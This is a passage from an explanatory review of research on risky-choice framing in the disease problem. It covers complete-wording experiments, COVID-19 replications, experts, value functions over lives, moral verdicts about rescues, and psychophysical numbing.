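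Fuzzy-trace theory also has gaps. One formal version implies that people would rather hear "no people will be saved" than "some people will not be saved", which is hard to believe. In one of DeKay's conditions, the sure option was that 400 people would not be saved, and the gamble was a two-thirds chance that no one would be saved. This version predicts that people will lean towards the gamble, but only 21 percent chose it, fewer than the 31 percent who gambled across all the gain-frame conditions.

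A simpler rule fits the data about as well. It scores each option +1 if its description mentions only the good part of the outcome, −1 if it mentions only the bad part and 0 if it mentions both. The rule predicts more gambling as the gamble's score rises relative to the sure option's. In the standard frames, the gamble scores 0, while the sure option scores +1 in the gain frame and −1 in the loss frame. The rule builds on the explicated valence account, which Mandel developed with Michael Tombu.

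The rule also correctly predicts that researchers can reverse the framing effect. In DeKay's experiment, 35 percent of participants gambled in the gain frame, where the sure option was that 400 people would not be saved, but only 26 percent gambled in the loss frame, where it was that 200 people would not die.

### What a choice of words reveals

Two sentences with the same factual content can still give a listener different information, because the speaker chose one over the other. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have developed this idea, which they call information leakage. In experiments by McKenzie and a colleague, people were more likely to call a half-filled glass "half empty" if it had started out full, and listeners who heard "half empty" guessed that it had, though neither description mentions the glass's history.

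On this view, an official in the disease problem who writes "200 people will be saved" probably thinks 200 is a good result compared with what would otherwise happen, while one who writes "400 people will die" probably thinks the programme is poor. A reader who knew nothing else could reasonably treat the wording as a hint about whether to choose the programme. Unlike the "at least" reading, this inference doesn't change the number, so a reader who is sure that exactly 200 people will survive can still take the hint. Adding "exactly" should therefore not remove it.

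In an experiment the hint carries no information, because the researcher assigns the frames at random, but a respondent who sees only one version cannot know that. A more serious difficulty is that much of the evidence for information leakage concerns descriptions of a single thing, such as a glass, or ground beef labelled by its lean or fat content, while the disease problem asks for a comparison and the gamble's wording also changes between frames. If readers took "saved" as praise for both programmes, it would not favour either. The explanation works only if readers take the hint mainly from the sure option, which is plausible because that option's description mentions only good or only bad results, while the gamble's mentions both.

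### How much survives complete wording

DeKay's experiment is the best test of complete descriptions. He assigned 477 people to problems that described what would happen to everyone under both options, and randomly varied which option came first. With the standard wording, 23.8 percent chose the gamble in the gain frame and 47.5 percent in the loss frame. With complete wording, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 percent. The framing effect therefore fell from about 24 percentage points to 10. The remaining effect was statistically significant whichever option came first.

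This also confirmed a result from *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, in which DeKay and Dou found a framing effect with complete wording in a group of 97 people. DeKay himself had doubted that finding because the group was so small.

Earlier studies probably missed the effect because they too were small, usually with fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions. If the true gap is 10 points, an experiment with 50 people in each frame and one choice per person would detect it only about one time in five. Most of those studies also took place outside the United States, and some used different procedures, so sampling error may not be the only reason.

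Complete wording reduced the share who gambled by almost 13 points in the loss frame but barely changed it in the gain frame. Most people took the sure option under both descriptions, so the remaining framing effect shifted choices but did not reverse the majority preference. Druckman's respondents were less cautious, with only 43 percent taking the sure option when they read about both survivors and deaths.

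The remaining 10 points may come from the phrases that complete the descriptions. "400 people will not be saved" sounds less grim than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" sounds less cheerful than "no people will die". "200 saved and 400 not saved" would then sound mildly good overall, and "400 die and 200 do not die" would sound mildly bad. DeKay added this to the scoring rule by letting a negative phrase such as "will not be saved" count for less than a full point. His best estimate scored that phrase −0.23 instead of −1. With both outcomes stated, the sure option then scores +0.39 in the gain frame and −0.39 in the loss frame, while the gamble still scores zero in both.

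With that change, the rule accounted for the difference between the frames, leaving no significant framing effect. He thought of the adjustment after seeing the data, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but the same value also worked in the two samples he and Dou had collected earlier.

The 10 points are an average over four problems, about people, crops, money and animals. The effect was significant in three of them, and only one was about human lives, so the figure for lives alone is less certain. When the wording is exact but omits the second number, the remaining effect is considerably larger, at 17 and 24 points in the two investment experiments and 38 among Simonsohn's students, who were choosing about lives.

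## Does the framing effect hold for experts and in real epidemics?

Most people who answered the disease problem before 2020 had never lived through an epidemic, and few had made a life-or-death decision. They may have treated it as a puzzle. People who had just spent months hearing about infections and deaths, or who face such choices at work, might read the options more carefully. If so, the wording should affect them less.

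### The disease problem during COVID-19

Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, tested the first possibility in an online survey of 1,000 Americans in September and October 2020. He asked them to imagine running pandemic policy for their state. Experts had reported that ending all remaining restrictions would cause 600 deaths per week, and respondents chose between two ways to relax the rules more gradually. In the gain frame, the first option would save 200 "of those 600 people", while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. In the loss frame, the first would result in 400 deaths, and the second in no deaths or 600, at the same odds. A third group read about both the survivors and the deaths, as one of Druckman's groups had in 2001.

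Gaines's *Appendix to Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (2025) gives the results, weighted to match the national population. The table compares the percentage who chose the sure option with the earlier figures.

| Outcomes described as | 1981 | Druckman, 2001 | Gaines, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72 | 68 | 57 |
| Both | | 43 | 66 |
| Deaths | 22 | 23 | 52 |

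The framing effect was 5 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With a little over 300 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 13 points. That rules out the 20 to 30 points typical of large replications, but not the 10 points that DeKay found with complete descriptions. Gaines also calculated a Bayes factor, which showed that the data were about three times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did.

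The results differed most from 1981 in the loss frame, where 52 percent took the sure option, up from 22 percent. Gaines had accidentally made the arithmetic in the gain frame easier by adding "of those 600", but he doubts this was the main cause because the biggest change was in the loss frame. He also made the deaths weekly, so a respondent could have imagined taking the gamble again each week, which over a year would save about as many people as the sure option. Both options were also ways of lifting restrictions, which Americans already disagreed about along party lines. Democrats showed a framing effect, though a much smaller one than in 1981, and Republicans and independents showed none.

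The group in Gaines's study that read about both survivors and deaths is harder to explain. It took the sure option more often than either of the other two groups, although Druckman's result suggested it should fall between them.

The framing effect seemed to be larger among respondents whom the epidemic had touched most closely, which is some evidence against the idea that a real epidemic makes people too serious to be swayed by wording. Among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, 66 percent took the sure option in the gain frame and 46 percent in the loss frame, compared with 54 and 48 percent among those who did not. The first group had only 77 people, so its 20-point gap could be chance (p ≈ 0.13). The gap was also larger among respondents who had lost sleep worrying about the pandemic than among those who had not (14 points versus −3), but these groups were small too.

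Gaines's estimate is unusually low compared with the 11 others from 2020 that he considers. Most of the others were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate, though none reached 50 points. It made little difference whether the problem was about COVID-19 or an unnamed disease.

The largest of these studies, *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021), found a framing effect of d = 0.69, larger than the 0.60 in Many Labs. It analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, surveyed between the end of March and the end of May 2020. The problem asked them to imagine an unusual disease in their own country. Im and Chen's 49-country results probably come from the same survey, so the two papers are not independent confirmations.

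Rachev and colleagues had predicted a larger effect because one theory of emotion holds that anxious people pay more attention to cues such as wording. In their sample, the framing effect was only slightly larger among people who were more stressed or more worried about the coronavirus. The comparison with Many Labs is imperfect because the 2020 participants were recruited through social media and were in many more countries, but the gap remained when Rachev and colleagues compared only the Americans in each dataset (0.75 against 0.63).

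Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022), in *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During The COVID-19 Pandemic*, ran the problem five times with American online respondents. Four versions were about a mayor preparing for a new coronavirus outbreak that would kill 600 residents, and the fifth kept the original wording. The framing effect was significant each time, but the pooled estimate was 15 points, about half the 29 points in five experiments from before the pandemic.

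The COVID-19 setting may explain some of that drop. Peyton and colleagues also repeated an experiment on shopping, in which more people will make a 20-minute trip to save $10 on a $30 item than on a $250 one. The gap was 15 percentage points when the items were a wall hanging and a vase, almost the same as before the pandemic, but 7 points when they were respirator masks and disinfecting wipes. Familiar, urgent subject matter might weaken the effect of the wording, though the difference between the two versions could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

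Otterbring and colleagues (2021), in *Replication and extension of framing effects to compliance with health behaviors during pandemics*, directly compared real diseases with an invented one. In two experiments, people took fewer risks when the description was positive, whether the disease was real or invented. They were also more risk averse overall when the pandemic was real. Rachev and colleagues found a small shift in the same direction, with the share taking the sure option roughly three percentage points higher than in Many Labs. Both results suggest that a real epidemic makes people somewhat more cautious whatever the wording, although Rachev and colleagues found no link between a person's stress or worry and a preference for the sure option.

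### Officials and intelligence agents

Kahneman wrote in 2011 that Tversky had given the disease problem to public-health officials, and that the wording had swayed them too. When they learned of the inconsistency, they responded with "embarrassed silence". Gaines quotes the story but gives no numbers, so it is best treated as an anecdote, though it concerns the people for whom the problem is most realistic.

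Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014) provide better evidence about another profession in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*. They gave intelligence agents, college students and adults who had finished college 30 risky-choice problems in gain and loss frames. Medical News Today reports that there were 36 agents and that the disease problem was one of the tasks. The agents showed a larger framing effect than the students and were more confident in their choices. The other adults were less susceptible than the agents and generally about as susceptible as the students, though sometimes more so.

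Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory predicts this result. As people gain experience, they learn to act on the gist of a situation instead of its details, which usually helps them. The theory also predicts that children are less susceptible than adults, and the British Psychological Society mentions this finding in its account of the study. Reyna and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the task for the students, who then became as susceptible as the agents.

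The agents' result also fits the idea that wording leaks information. Intelligence agents read reports for a living and have good reason to ask why a writer chose one phrase over another. If they do this more than students, they will respond more to "saved" and "die" without having reasoned any worse. The sample was also small, with only 36 agents. Their answers to 30 problems measure each person's susceptibility well, but they do not show how far other agents would respond in the same way, let alone epidemiologists or rescue commanders.

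The study is at least evidence against the assumption that professional experience keeps people from being influenced by the wording. Experience may still help in narrower ways. Peters and Levin's more numerate students seemed to rely less on the frame, and statistical expertise differs from expertise in intelligence work.

### Physicians and descriptions of treatments

The best-known evidence about physicians comes from a related but different problem. In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Tversky and two colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gave a clear advantage over five years but carried a slightly larger immediate risk, according to *Flipping Patients and Frames*, an essay on how doctors talk with patients.

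Some respondents read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and the period after it, and 34 are alive five years later. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, but only 22 are alive after five years. Other respondents read the same figures as deaths, with 10 people dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Overall, 18 percent of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read the mortality figures. The effect was at least as large among physicians as among patients.

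Neither treatment here is a sure option, since most patients die within five years of either, so the study provides little evidence about whether physicians prefer certainty to a gamble. Reading about survivors makes people avoid the risky option in the disease problem, but in this study it makes them more willing to accept the treatment that might kill them within weeks.

Prospect theory can explain both results with the same value function. With the exponent of 0.88 used for the disease problem, increasing survivors from 90 to 100 adds about 5.1 to a treatment's value, because the curve for gains is flatter at high numbers. Reducing deaths from 10 to none adds about 7.6, because the curve for losses is steepest near zero. Radiation's immediate safety therefore counts for more when outcomes are described as deaths. Averaging treatment studies together with the disease problem could show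 little effect of wording on risk-taking even if wording strongly affected both.

Later studies of treatment choices found the same pattern. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people playing a doctor or a patient chose surgery more often after reading survival figures than after reading mortality figures. People who saw both figures chose much like those who saw only survival. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, includes a similar result for a choice between a more toxic, more effective treatment and a milder one. The toxic treatment was less attractive in the negative wording than in either the positive or the mixed one. When people see both outcomes in these problems, the survival figures seem to influence them more, unlike in Druckman's experiment.

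Another study in that review, on the choice between surgery and radiation, suggests that wording matters less to people who rely on personal experience. Woodhead and colleagues (2011) distinguished these people from those who decided mainly from the figures they were given, and the review reports that positive wording shifted the second group towards surgery. Physicians have a great deal of experience, so wording could matter less to them when they know a treatment well. The 1982 study does not support this, but its physicians were choosing for themselves as patients, not treating anyone.

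Evidence from actual clinical work is looser. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of emergency care outside hospitals, lists three studies that report framing effects, including one in which examples came up in 5 of 10 interviews. Its definition covers any influence of how information is presented, such as what a paramedic emphasises when handing over a patient. That emphasis may give the doctor real information about the patient. The studies therefore show that presentation matters in clinical work, but not that clinicians respond differently to two equivalent descriptions.

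### Choices with real consequences

The choices in these experiments were hypothetical, so no one's answers affected whether anyone lived or died. Gaines's respondents had lived through a pandemic, which made the scenario more realistic, but he acknowledges that their choices were still not real.

Experimenters can give choices real consequences by donating to a charity according to what participants choose. The economist Christine Exley did this in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), with sure and risky payments to participants and to a charity. Participants treated risk to the charity much as they treated risk to themselves when they did not have to trade their own money against the charity's. When they did have to make that trade-off, they became more averse to risk for the charity and less averse to risk for themselves, which gave them a reason to keep the money. Exley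 did not compare gain and loss frames, and the stakes were dollars, not lives. The disease problem does not test for this effect, because its respondents give up nothing of their own under either programme.

A weaker test is whether people's answers to the disease problem correlate with their behaviour. Reyna has argued that they should, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making* reports her remark that framing effects predict real-world behaviour. Rachev and colleagues found no such link for COVID-19. Respondents rated how far they had done everything they could to reduce the spread of the virus, and this rating was unrelated both to choosing the sure option and to the size of the framing effect. The sample of more than 88,000 people was large enough to detect even a modest association. However, the measure was a single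 self-report about everyday conduct, and distancing has little in common with choosing a programme for 600 strangers.

Attempts to influence behaviour through wording have had little success either. Rachev and colleagues describe a study in which people read either that a lockdown could save 100,000 lives or that 100,000 people could die without one. The wording did not change how long they thought the measures should last. In another study, describing safety advice in terms of losses made people more anxious but did not change what they intended to do. Otterbring and colleagues found that highly emotional people were more willing to follow health advice after positive wording, but only when the disease was real. That effect appeared in one subgroup and one condition, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. These studies measured opinions about the measures or willingness to follow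 advice, not choices between a sure option and a gamble, so they do not contradict the results on risk-taking.

Real programmes also have political supporters, and Druckman showed in 2001 that the framing effect weakened when he replaced "Program A" and "Program B" with "the Democrats' Program" and "the Republicans' Program". Peyton and colleagues repeated this during the pandemic. Among Democrats, the effect fell from 15 points with neutral labels to 5 points, which was no longer significant, when the sure option was the Republicans' programme. Among Republicans, it fell from 20 points to 6 when the sure option was the Democrats' programme. The effect was also smaller than with neutral labels when the sure option belonged to the respondent's own party.

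An official whose only information is a one-sided summary is in much the same position as a respondent, and the evidence from agents and physicians gives no reason to expect her to be immune to framing. The questionnaire is a poorer guide to her decision when she has seen both the expected deaths and the expected survivors, knows who supports each programme and must justify the cost. Gaines suggests studying how public support for actual policies changed with the way officials described them. That would be difficult with COVID-19, because politicians talked haphazardly about lives saved and lives lost, often while also changing the policy.

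## What risks do people take with lives when both outcomes are stated?

Experiments that stated both how many people would live and how many would die produced different results. In Druckman's experiment, 43 percent of respondents took the sure option, and in Gaines's, 66 percent did. Neither figure measures how strong the preferences were, because each respondent only picked a programme. Someone who barely prefers saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600 gives the same answer as someone who would settle for saving 100 for certain.

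To measure the strength of a preference, researchers ask people for a number that makes two options equally good. They can draw a person's value function from several such numbers.

### Building a value function from answers

The coin-flip procedure that gets around probability weighting is called the gamble-tradeoff method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published in 1996. The following chain of questions, with invented answers, applies it to deaths.

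A coin flip decides how many people die under each of two programmes. Under programme A, 200 die on heads and 100 on tails. Under programme B, 50 die on tails, and the respondent states how many deaths on heads would make B as bad as A. She says 290. The experimenter replaces A's 200 with 290 and asks again, then repeats this for two more rounds.

| Deaths on heads under A | Her answer for B | Extra deaths she accepts |
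|---|---|---|
| 200 | 290 | 90 |
| 290 | 400 | 110 |
| 400 | 525 | 125 |
| 525 | 670 | 145 |

Each increase makes up for the same change on tails, so all four are equally bad in her eyes. Write v(−200) for the value she gives to 200 deaths, and a and b for the weights she gives to heads and tails. Her first answer means that

a·v(−200) + b·v(−100) = a·v(−290) + b·v(−50).

Her second answer gives the same equation with 290 and 400 in place of 200 and 290. Rearranging the two shows that

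v(−200) − v(−290) = (b/a) × [v(−50) − v(−100)] = v(−290) − v(−400).

The unknown ratio b/a is the same in both rounds, so it cancels. In some theories, including the 1992 version of prospect theory, an outcome's weight depends on whether it is the better or the worse one. The ratio still cancels under these theories because heads gives the worse outcome in every round.

The four steps are equally bad to her, but they grow from 90 deaths to 145. Each further death adds less to how bad she finds the outcome, so her value function for deaths is convex. Two of the steps lie between 200 and 400 deaths and two between 400 and 670, so 400 is her halfway point. If she gives each side of a coin a weight of one half, a flip between 200 and 670 deaths is as bad to her as 400 certain deaths. The flip kills 435 people on average, so she would rather take it than accept 435 certain deaths. She would choose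 the 435 certain deaths if she gave the worse side a weight above about 0.57, and her weight cannot be inferred from the chain.

Rules of thumb can also produce a curve. Someone who trades deaths one for one would add 50 each time and answer 250, 300 and 350, which gives a straight line. Someone who always raises the number by 40 percent would answer 280, 390 and 550, and her function would look convex even if she had no settled view about large death tolls.

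In *Risk preferences regarding multiple fatalities*, Abrahamsson and Tehler (2006; also cited as Abrahamsson and Johansson) used a tradeoff method with 87 people in Sweden, in two groups that knew about risk and crisis management from their work or education. The questions covered accidents with between 0 and 1,000 deaths. Most people's value functions were convex, so they classed the majority as risk seeking. In a master's thesis at Lund University, *The risk preferences of the general public regarding multiple fatalities*, Wilhelmsson and Wulff (2007) put similar questions to members of the public to check whether this attitude was peculiar to experts, and found much the same attitude. They also studied the method's biases and the strategies their respondents used, which matter because a rule of thumb can easily distort the value function.

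Both studies counted deaths rather than survivors. The Swedish results fit prospect theory, which predicts a convex function for losses, but they don't show whether the same people would have been cautious about numbers of lives saved. They also conflict with at least one other study, listed in Rheinberger and Treich's review. In 1991, Hubert and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of gambles, with between 10 and 1,000 deaths, and found that they preferred the less spread-out risk.

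### Lives compared with money

The tradeoff method measures only the value function. Kemel and Paraschiv (2015), in *Decisions about Human Lives*, estimated the value function along with the other parts of prospect theory, probability weighting and loss aversion (the extra weight given to losses). They made separate estimates for human lives and public money.

Respondents compared a gamble with a series of sure options. For example, the gamble might save 100 people or nobody, at even odds. The first sure option saves 50, the gamble's expected number. If the respondent takes the sure option, the next one saves fewer people, and if she gambles, the next one saves more. After five or six choices, the experimenters know to within five lives how many people saved for certain she considers as good as the gamble. If that number is about 37, she is risk averse, because she would give up about 13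 expected survivors to avoid the risk.

That answer could come from someone like Buchak's Alice, who has a concave value function, or someone like Bob, who gives less weight to the chance of a better outcome. A second gamble saves 50 or 100 people at even odds. Someone like Alice should consider it as good as saving about 74 people for certain, and someone like Bob about 69. That gap is hardly wider than the five-life margin on each answer, so to tell the two apart, experimenters need many questions and a statistical model that allows for careless answers.

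Measuring loss aversion requires a different kind of question, one that asks how many deaths people would accept on one side of a coin flip if the other side saves 20 people. If we ignore curvature in the value function, someone who weighs losses and gains equally would accept up to 20 deaths, and someone who gives losses double weight would accept up to 10. Loss aversion matters for policies that can do harm as well as good, such as a new vaccine with a rare fatal side effect.

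The economists Kemel and Paraschiv found that people treated lives and money differently, especially when there were losses. People were more loss averse about lives than about money. In 2015 Kemel and Paraschiv reported that people gave more weight to the chance of losing lives than to the chance of losing money, but in 2018 they reported the opposite. The later result should take precedence, and it would make people readier to gamble over deaths than over lost money. The finding on loss aversion is safer because it was the same both times.

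Either result is awkward for cost-benefit analysis, which usually gives each life a money value and then treats uncertainty about deaths as uncertainty about money. People who dislike causing a death more than they dislike an equivalent financial loss would reject some policies that pass such an analysis.

### Rescues from fires, crashes and shipwrecks

Respondents in *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* tended to favour risky rescues. Yet most of those whose value functions the experimenters measured saw each additional death as worse than the last, which should have made them cautious.

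The second set of experiments resolved this by showing that most respondents gave the chance of the bad outcome less weight than its stated size, whether that chance was small or large. Suppose the choice is between 10 certain deaths and an even chance of 20 deaths or none, and the badness of x deaths is x^1.2. Ten deaths then score 15.8 and twenty score 36.4. With a weight of one half, the gamble scores 18.2, which is worse than the sure option. If the respondent gives the even chance a weight of 0.4, the gamble scores 14.6 and she takes it. She gambles at any weight below about 0.44, so a modest amount of optimism is enough.

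In choices about money, by contrast, people tend to give unlikely losses too much weight, which is one reason they buy insurance. The respondents may have been thinking like rescuers, who are expected to try, or may have assumed that a determined crew would do better than the stated odds.

The Swedish respondents and the rescue respondents both leaned towards risk, but for different reasons. Explaining the odds more carefully might change the mind of someone who gambles because she treats an even chance of disaster as 40 percent, but it won't change the mind of someone who gambles because the 400th death troubles her less than the 200th. The two studies produced opposite curves, but they differ in too many ways (the people, the size of the accidents, the urgency of the story) to tell which difference was responsible.

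### What people think a rescuer must do

All these experiments asked for preferences. Yeo instead asked for moral judgments about a case that stated both survivors and deaths for every option. Participants imagined captaining a ship in a storm and finding 50 people on a remote island. One rescue had a 90 percent chance of saving all 50 and a 10 percent chance that all of them would die. The other would save exactly 45 people, chosen by lottery, and 5 would die. For half of the participants, the chance of saving everyone was 10 percent, and the sure rescue saved 5.

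The lottery removes fairness as a possible reason for preferring the gamble, because each islander has a 90 percent chance of surviving whichever rescue the captain chooses. The options differ only in whether the islanders live or die together.

A second group read about a toxic gas leak on a factory floor with 50 people. A bystander could either disperse the gas, which would kill everyone or no one, or concentrate it on some of the people, killing a fixed number. The probabilities and death tolls were the same as on the island, but the bystander's choice directed a harm.

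Participants could answer that the sure option was morally required, that the gamble was required, or that either was permissible. Yeo treats these as the moral versions of risk aversion, risk seeking and risk neutrality. Earlier questions did not clearly separate these views. Ryazanov and colleagues (2021), for example, asked people how confident they were that someone should take the risky option. A middling score could come from a person who is sure that both options are fine, or from one who can't decide whether the gamble is obligatory or wrong. In 2018, the same group asked people to rate an action from permissible to impermissible, a scale that could not show whether anyone thought the action was required.

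Yeo recruited 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 50 cents each. About half failed an attention check, which left 201 responses, 98 about the island and 103 about the gas. Moral risk aversion was the least common verdict in both cases. The test statistics imply that 22 to 28 percent of participants called the sure option required, and that no verdict attracted more than about 45 percent.

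Philosophers have offered reasons for each verdict. The sure rescue might be right because a captain who doesn't know the islanders' own attitudes to risk owes them caution, or because the captain has a duty to prevent the worst outcome, in which all 50 die. Frances Kamm's appeal to solidarity supports the gamble, since people in danger together should perhaps all get a serious chance, even if that means they may all die. Risk neutrality follows from counting lives equally and averaging over chances. Yeo takes the popularity of the risk-seeking and risk-neutral verdicts as some evidence for theories that support them, and as surprising evidence against risk aversion, which many philosophers have favoured.

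The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The three shares did not differ significantly from equal thirds in either case (p = 0.065 for the island and 0.081 for the gas), but random clicking would also produce equal thirds. The attention check removed many random clickers, but half the sample failed it, so some who passed probably did so by luck. Their answers would make the three verdicts look more evenly matched than they are.

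### Do the odds change the verdict?

In choices about money, people's attitude to risk changes with the odds. Yeo cites a study in which people were risk averse when a $100 prize was likely and risk seeking when it was unlikely. On average, they would pay $63 for a 90 percent chance of the prize, which has an expected value of $90, but $10 for a 5 percent chance, which has an expected value of only $5.

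Prospect theory predicts the same switch on the island. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, which come from money gambles, give a 90 percent chance a weight of about 0.71 and a 10 percent chance a weight of about 0.19. With the exponent of 0.88, saving 45 people is worth 91 percent as much as saving 50, so saving 45 for sure beats a 90 percent chance of saving 50. Saving 5 people is worth 13 percent as much as saving 50, so a 10 percent chance of saving 50 beats saving 5 for sure. The theory predicts the same two choices when deaths are counted instead of survivors, so the island is a cleaner test of probability weighting than the disease problem.

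The verdicts showed no such switch. Their pattern did not differ significantly between the 90 and 10 percent versions, either for the island (p = 0.63) or for the gas (p = 0.47). With about 50 people in each version, though, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of nearly 30 percentage points or more in the share giving a particular verdict, so it could easily have missed a smaller switch.

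Yeo cares about the odds because if people's verdicts switched between caution and risk as the odds changed, that would be a reason to distrust them. If a captain must take the sure rescue to prevent the worst outcome, she must do so whether the chance of saving everyone is 90 percent or 10 percent. Someone who demanded caution in one case and risk in the other would probably be wrong in at least one of them. Solidarity is an exception, since a 90 percent chance may be large enough to be worth sharing when a 10 percent chance is not. But that would justify gambling when success is likely and not when it is unlikely, and people do the reverse with money.

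In 2021, Ryazanov and colleagues did find that moral judgments depended on the odds. But their dilemmas had a different structure, in which someone can save some people for certain by putting others at risk. In a case of this type, five people will die unless a bystander diverts the danger to a place where it has a 10 percent chance of killing 50. Changing the odds may alter how seriously the bystander wrongs the 50, as well as how large a risk she takes. The difference in the questions may matter too, since Ryazanov and colleagues averaged people's confidence and Yeo counted verdicts.

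Yeo also tried cases in which only one person's life is at stake. In one, a bystander finds a poisoned stranger and can give either an antidote that adds exactly 9 years of life or one that has a 90 percent chance of adding 10 years and otherwise does nothing. In another version, the choice is between 1 certain year and a 10 percent chance of 10. Of another 400 recruits, 189 gave usable answers. The 97 who read about the antidote split almost evenly among the three verdicts, with 28 to 38 percent choosing each. Of the 92 who read about a gas leak that would shorten one person's life, 42 to 52 percent called both options permissible. This was the only one of the four cases in which the verdicts differed significantly from equal thirds. Changing the odds made no significant difference in either case.

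Yeo suggests that moral risk aversion is more popular when a choice affects one person's remaining years than when it decides how many people live. One might expect this because a tenth year may be worth less to someone than her first, while the fiftieth islander loses as much as the first. But he bases the comparison on the higher p-value in the antidote case, and p-values from separate tests do not measure the difference between two groups, so the share of risk-averse verdicts may have risen by ten points or hardly at all.

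### One average, many attitudes

When researchers describe outcomes only as deaths, most people prefer the gamble. Rheinberger and Treich report that at least 70 percent of people took it in every version of a 1983 study by Baruch Fischhoff, which varied both the number of deaths and the odds. When descriptions also include the survivors, this preference weakens, as in Druckman's experiment, or reverses, as in Gaines's. Yeo's results are harder to compare because he offered a way to avoid choosing, and a large share of his participants used it. Some of Druckman's and Gaines's respondents might also have called both programmes acceptable if given the option.

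A population can look risk neutral on average even when most of its members are not. For example, a third might insist on the sure rescue, a third might insist on the gamble and a third might accept either. The 87 Swedes were less divided, but some of them had value functions that were not convex. Kemel and Paraschiv's statistical model lets the value function be concave for one respondent and convex for another. A model that assumed one typical person would produce a nearly straight line that fits neither respondent.

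Some of the variation may come from what people have recently seen rather than from lasting differences in character. In an experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, Olivola and Sagara (2009) showed people differently shaped distributions of death tolls before giving them the disease problem, and this changed which programme they chose. This suggests that people judge a death toll against others they have come across. If so, a value function measured in Sweden in 2006 partly reflects the disasters Swedes had been reading about, and the same questions might have produced a different curve after a year with more large accidents in the news.

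## Do people value lives saved by number or by proportion?

A programme that saves 4,500 refugees saves about 41 percent of a camp of 11,000 but less than 2 percent of a camp of 250,000. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked whether people value the programme equally in both camps. They expected people to favour the smaller camp, and they called this tendency psychophysical numbing, after psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on the strength of its cause. A candle makes less difference in a well-lit room than in a dark one, and 4,500 survivors may likewise make less of an impression when 250,000 people are in danger.

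### Refugee camps and disease treatments

In their first experiment, 54 students imagined being an official of a small developing country who had to compare four programmes of similar cost. One would create jobs and another would repair roads. The other two would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees with cholera in Zaire by providing clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with the jobs and roads programmes, but not with the other water programme, on a scale from −6 to +6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The small-camp programme averaged +0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20.

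That gap is statistically significant but modest for a 13-point scale. When the students were then asked directly where it was better to save lives, 44 percent chose the smaller camp, 14 percent chose the larger camp, and 42 percent had no preference. Students could have practical reasons to favour the smaller camp, since scarce water might start a riot in a huge one, or the survivors might catch cholera again. But only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned infection, and several of them gave it as a reason to help the larger camp.

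A second experiment asked 162 students to rate, from 0 to 8, the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would cover an extra 45 percent of the patients' need for clean water in a camp of 11,000, and an extra 2 percent in a camp of 250,000. Ratings averaged 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. Students would send the plane to a small camp 93 percent of the time and to a large camp 59 percent of the time. These figures leave out the 17 percent of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save many more people in the small camps.

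The third experiment instead asked 165 students to imagine heading a charity and say how many lives a new treatment must save per year to deserve a $10 million grant. They answered for three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65 percent of the students required more lives for the deadlier diseases, and the median answers in this group were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28 percent gave the same number for all three diseases, with a median of 100.

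In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), Slovic infers that respondents valued saving 9,000 people from the smallest disease more than saving ten times as many from the largest. But the minimum number of lives they required is a poor measure of value. The students had no way of knowing how many lives $10 million normally saves, so they may have guessed from the size of the disease. A treatment that saves 9,000 people out of 290,000 could look weak and easy for a rival institution to beat.

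The same students then ranked three grant proposals with known results. One treatment would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the last 20,000 of 290,000. This time 60 percent ranked the proposals by the number of lives saved, and only 16 percent by the proportion.

### Which results replicated?

In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that camp size accounts for, excluding variation due to the other factors in the design.

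| Experiment | Partial eta squared | Camp that people favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 lives, original | 0.14 | Smaller |
| 4,500 lives, three repetitions | 0.06, 0.21, 0.13 | Larger |
| Water plane, original | 0.55 | Smaller |
| Water plane, two repetitions | 0.62, 0.24 | Smaller |

The plane experiment replicated both times. The comparison of 4,500 lives in two camps did not replicate in any of three attempts, and the results leaned in the opposite direction each time. Ziano and colleagues call this reversed pattern psychophysical sensitization. They did not repeat the experiment about grants.

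They suggest several possible causes for the difference, including how people compared the programmes, how much they knew, their politics and a wish to put their own country first. Differences between the original designs may also help explain it. In the plane experiment, students read the percentages, for example that aid would rise from 5 to 7 percent of the need. In the other experiment, they read only the number of lives and the size of the camp, and had to work out the proportion themselves. They were also comparing foreign aid with roads and jobs at home, and a camp of 250,000 may look like a better reason to put off road repairs than a smaller one. If so, numbing depends on whether the description makes the proportion easy to see, and a large disaster does not automatically reduce people's concern.

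### A curve that flattens

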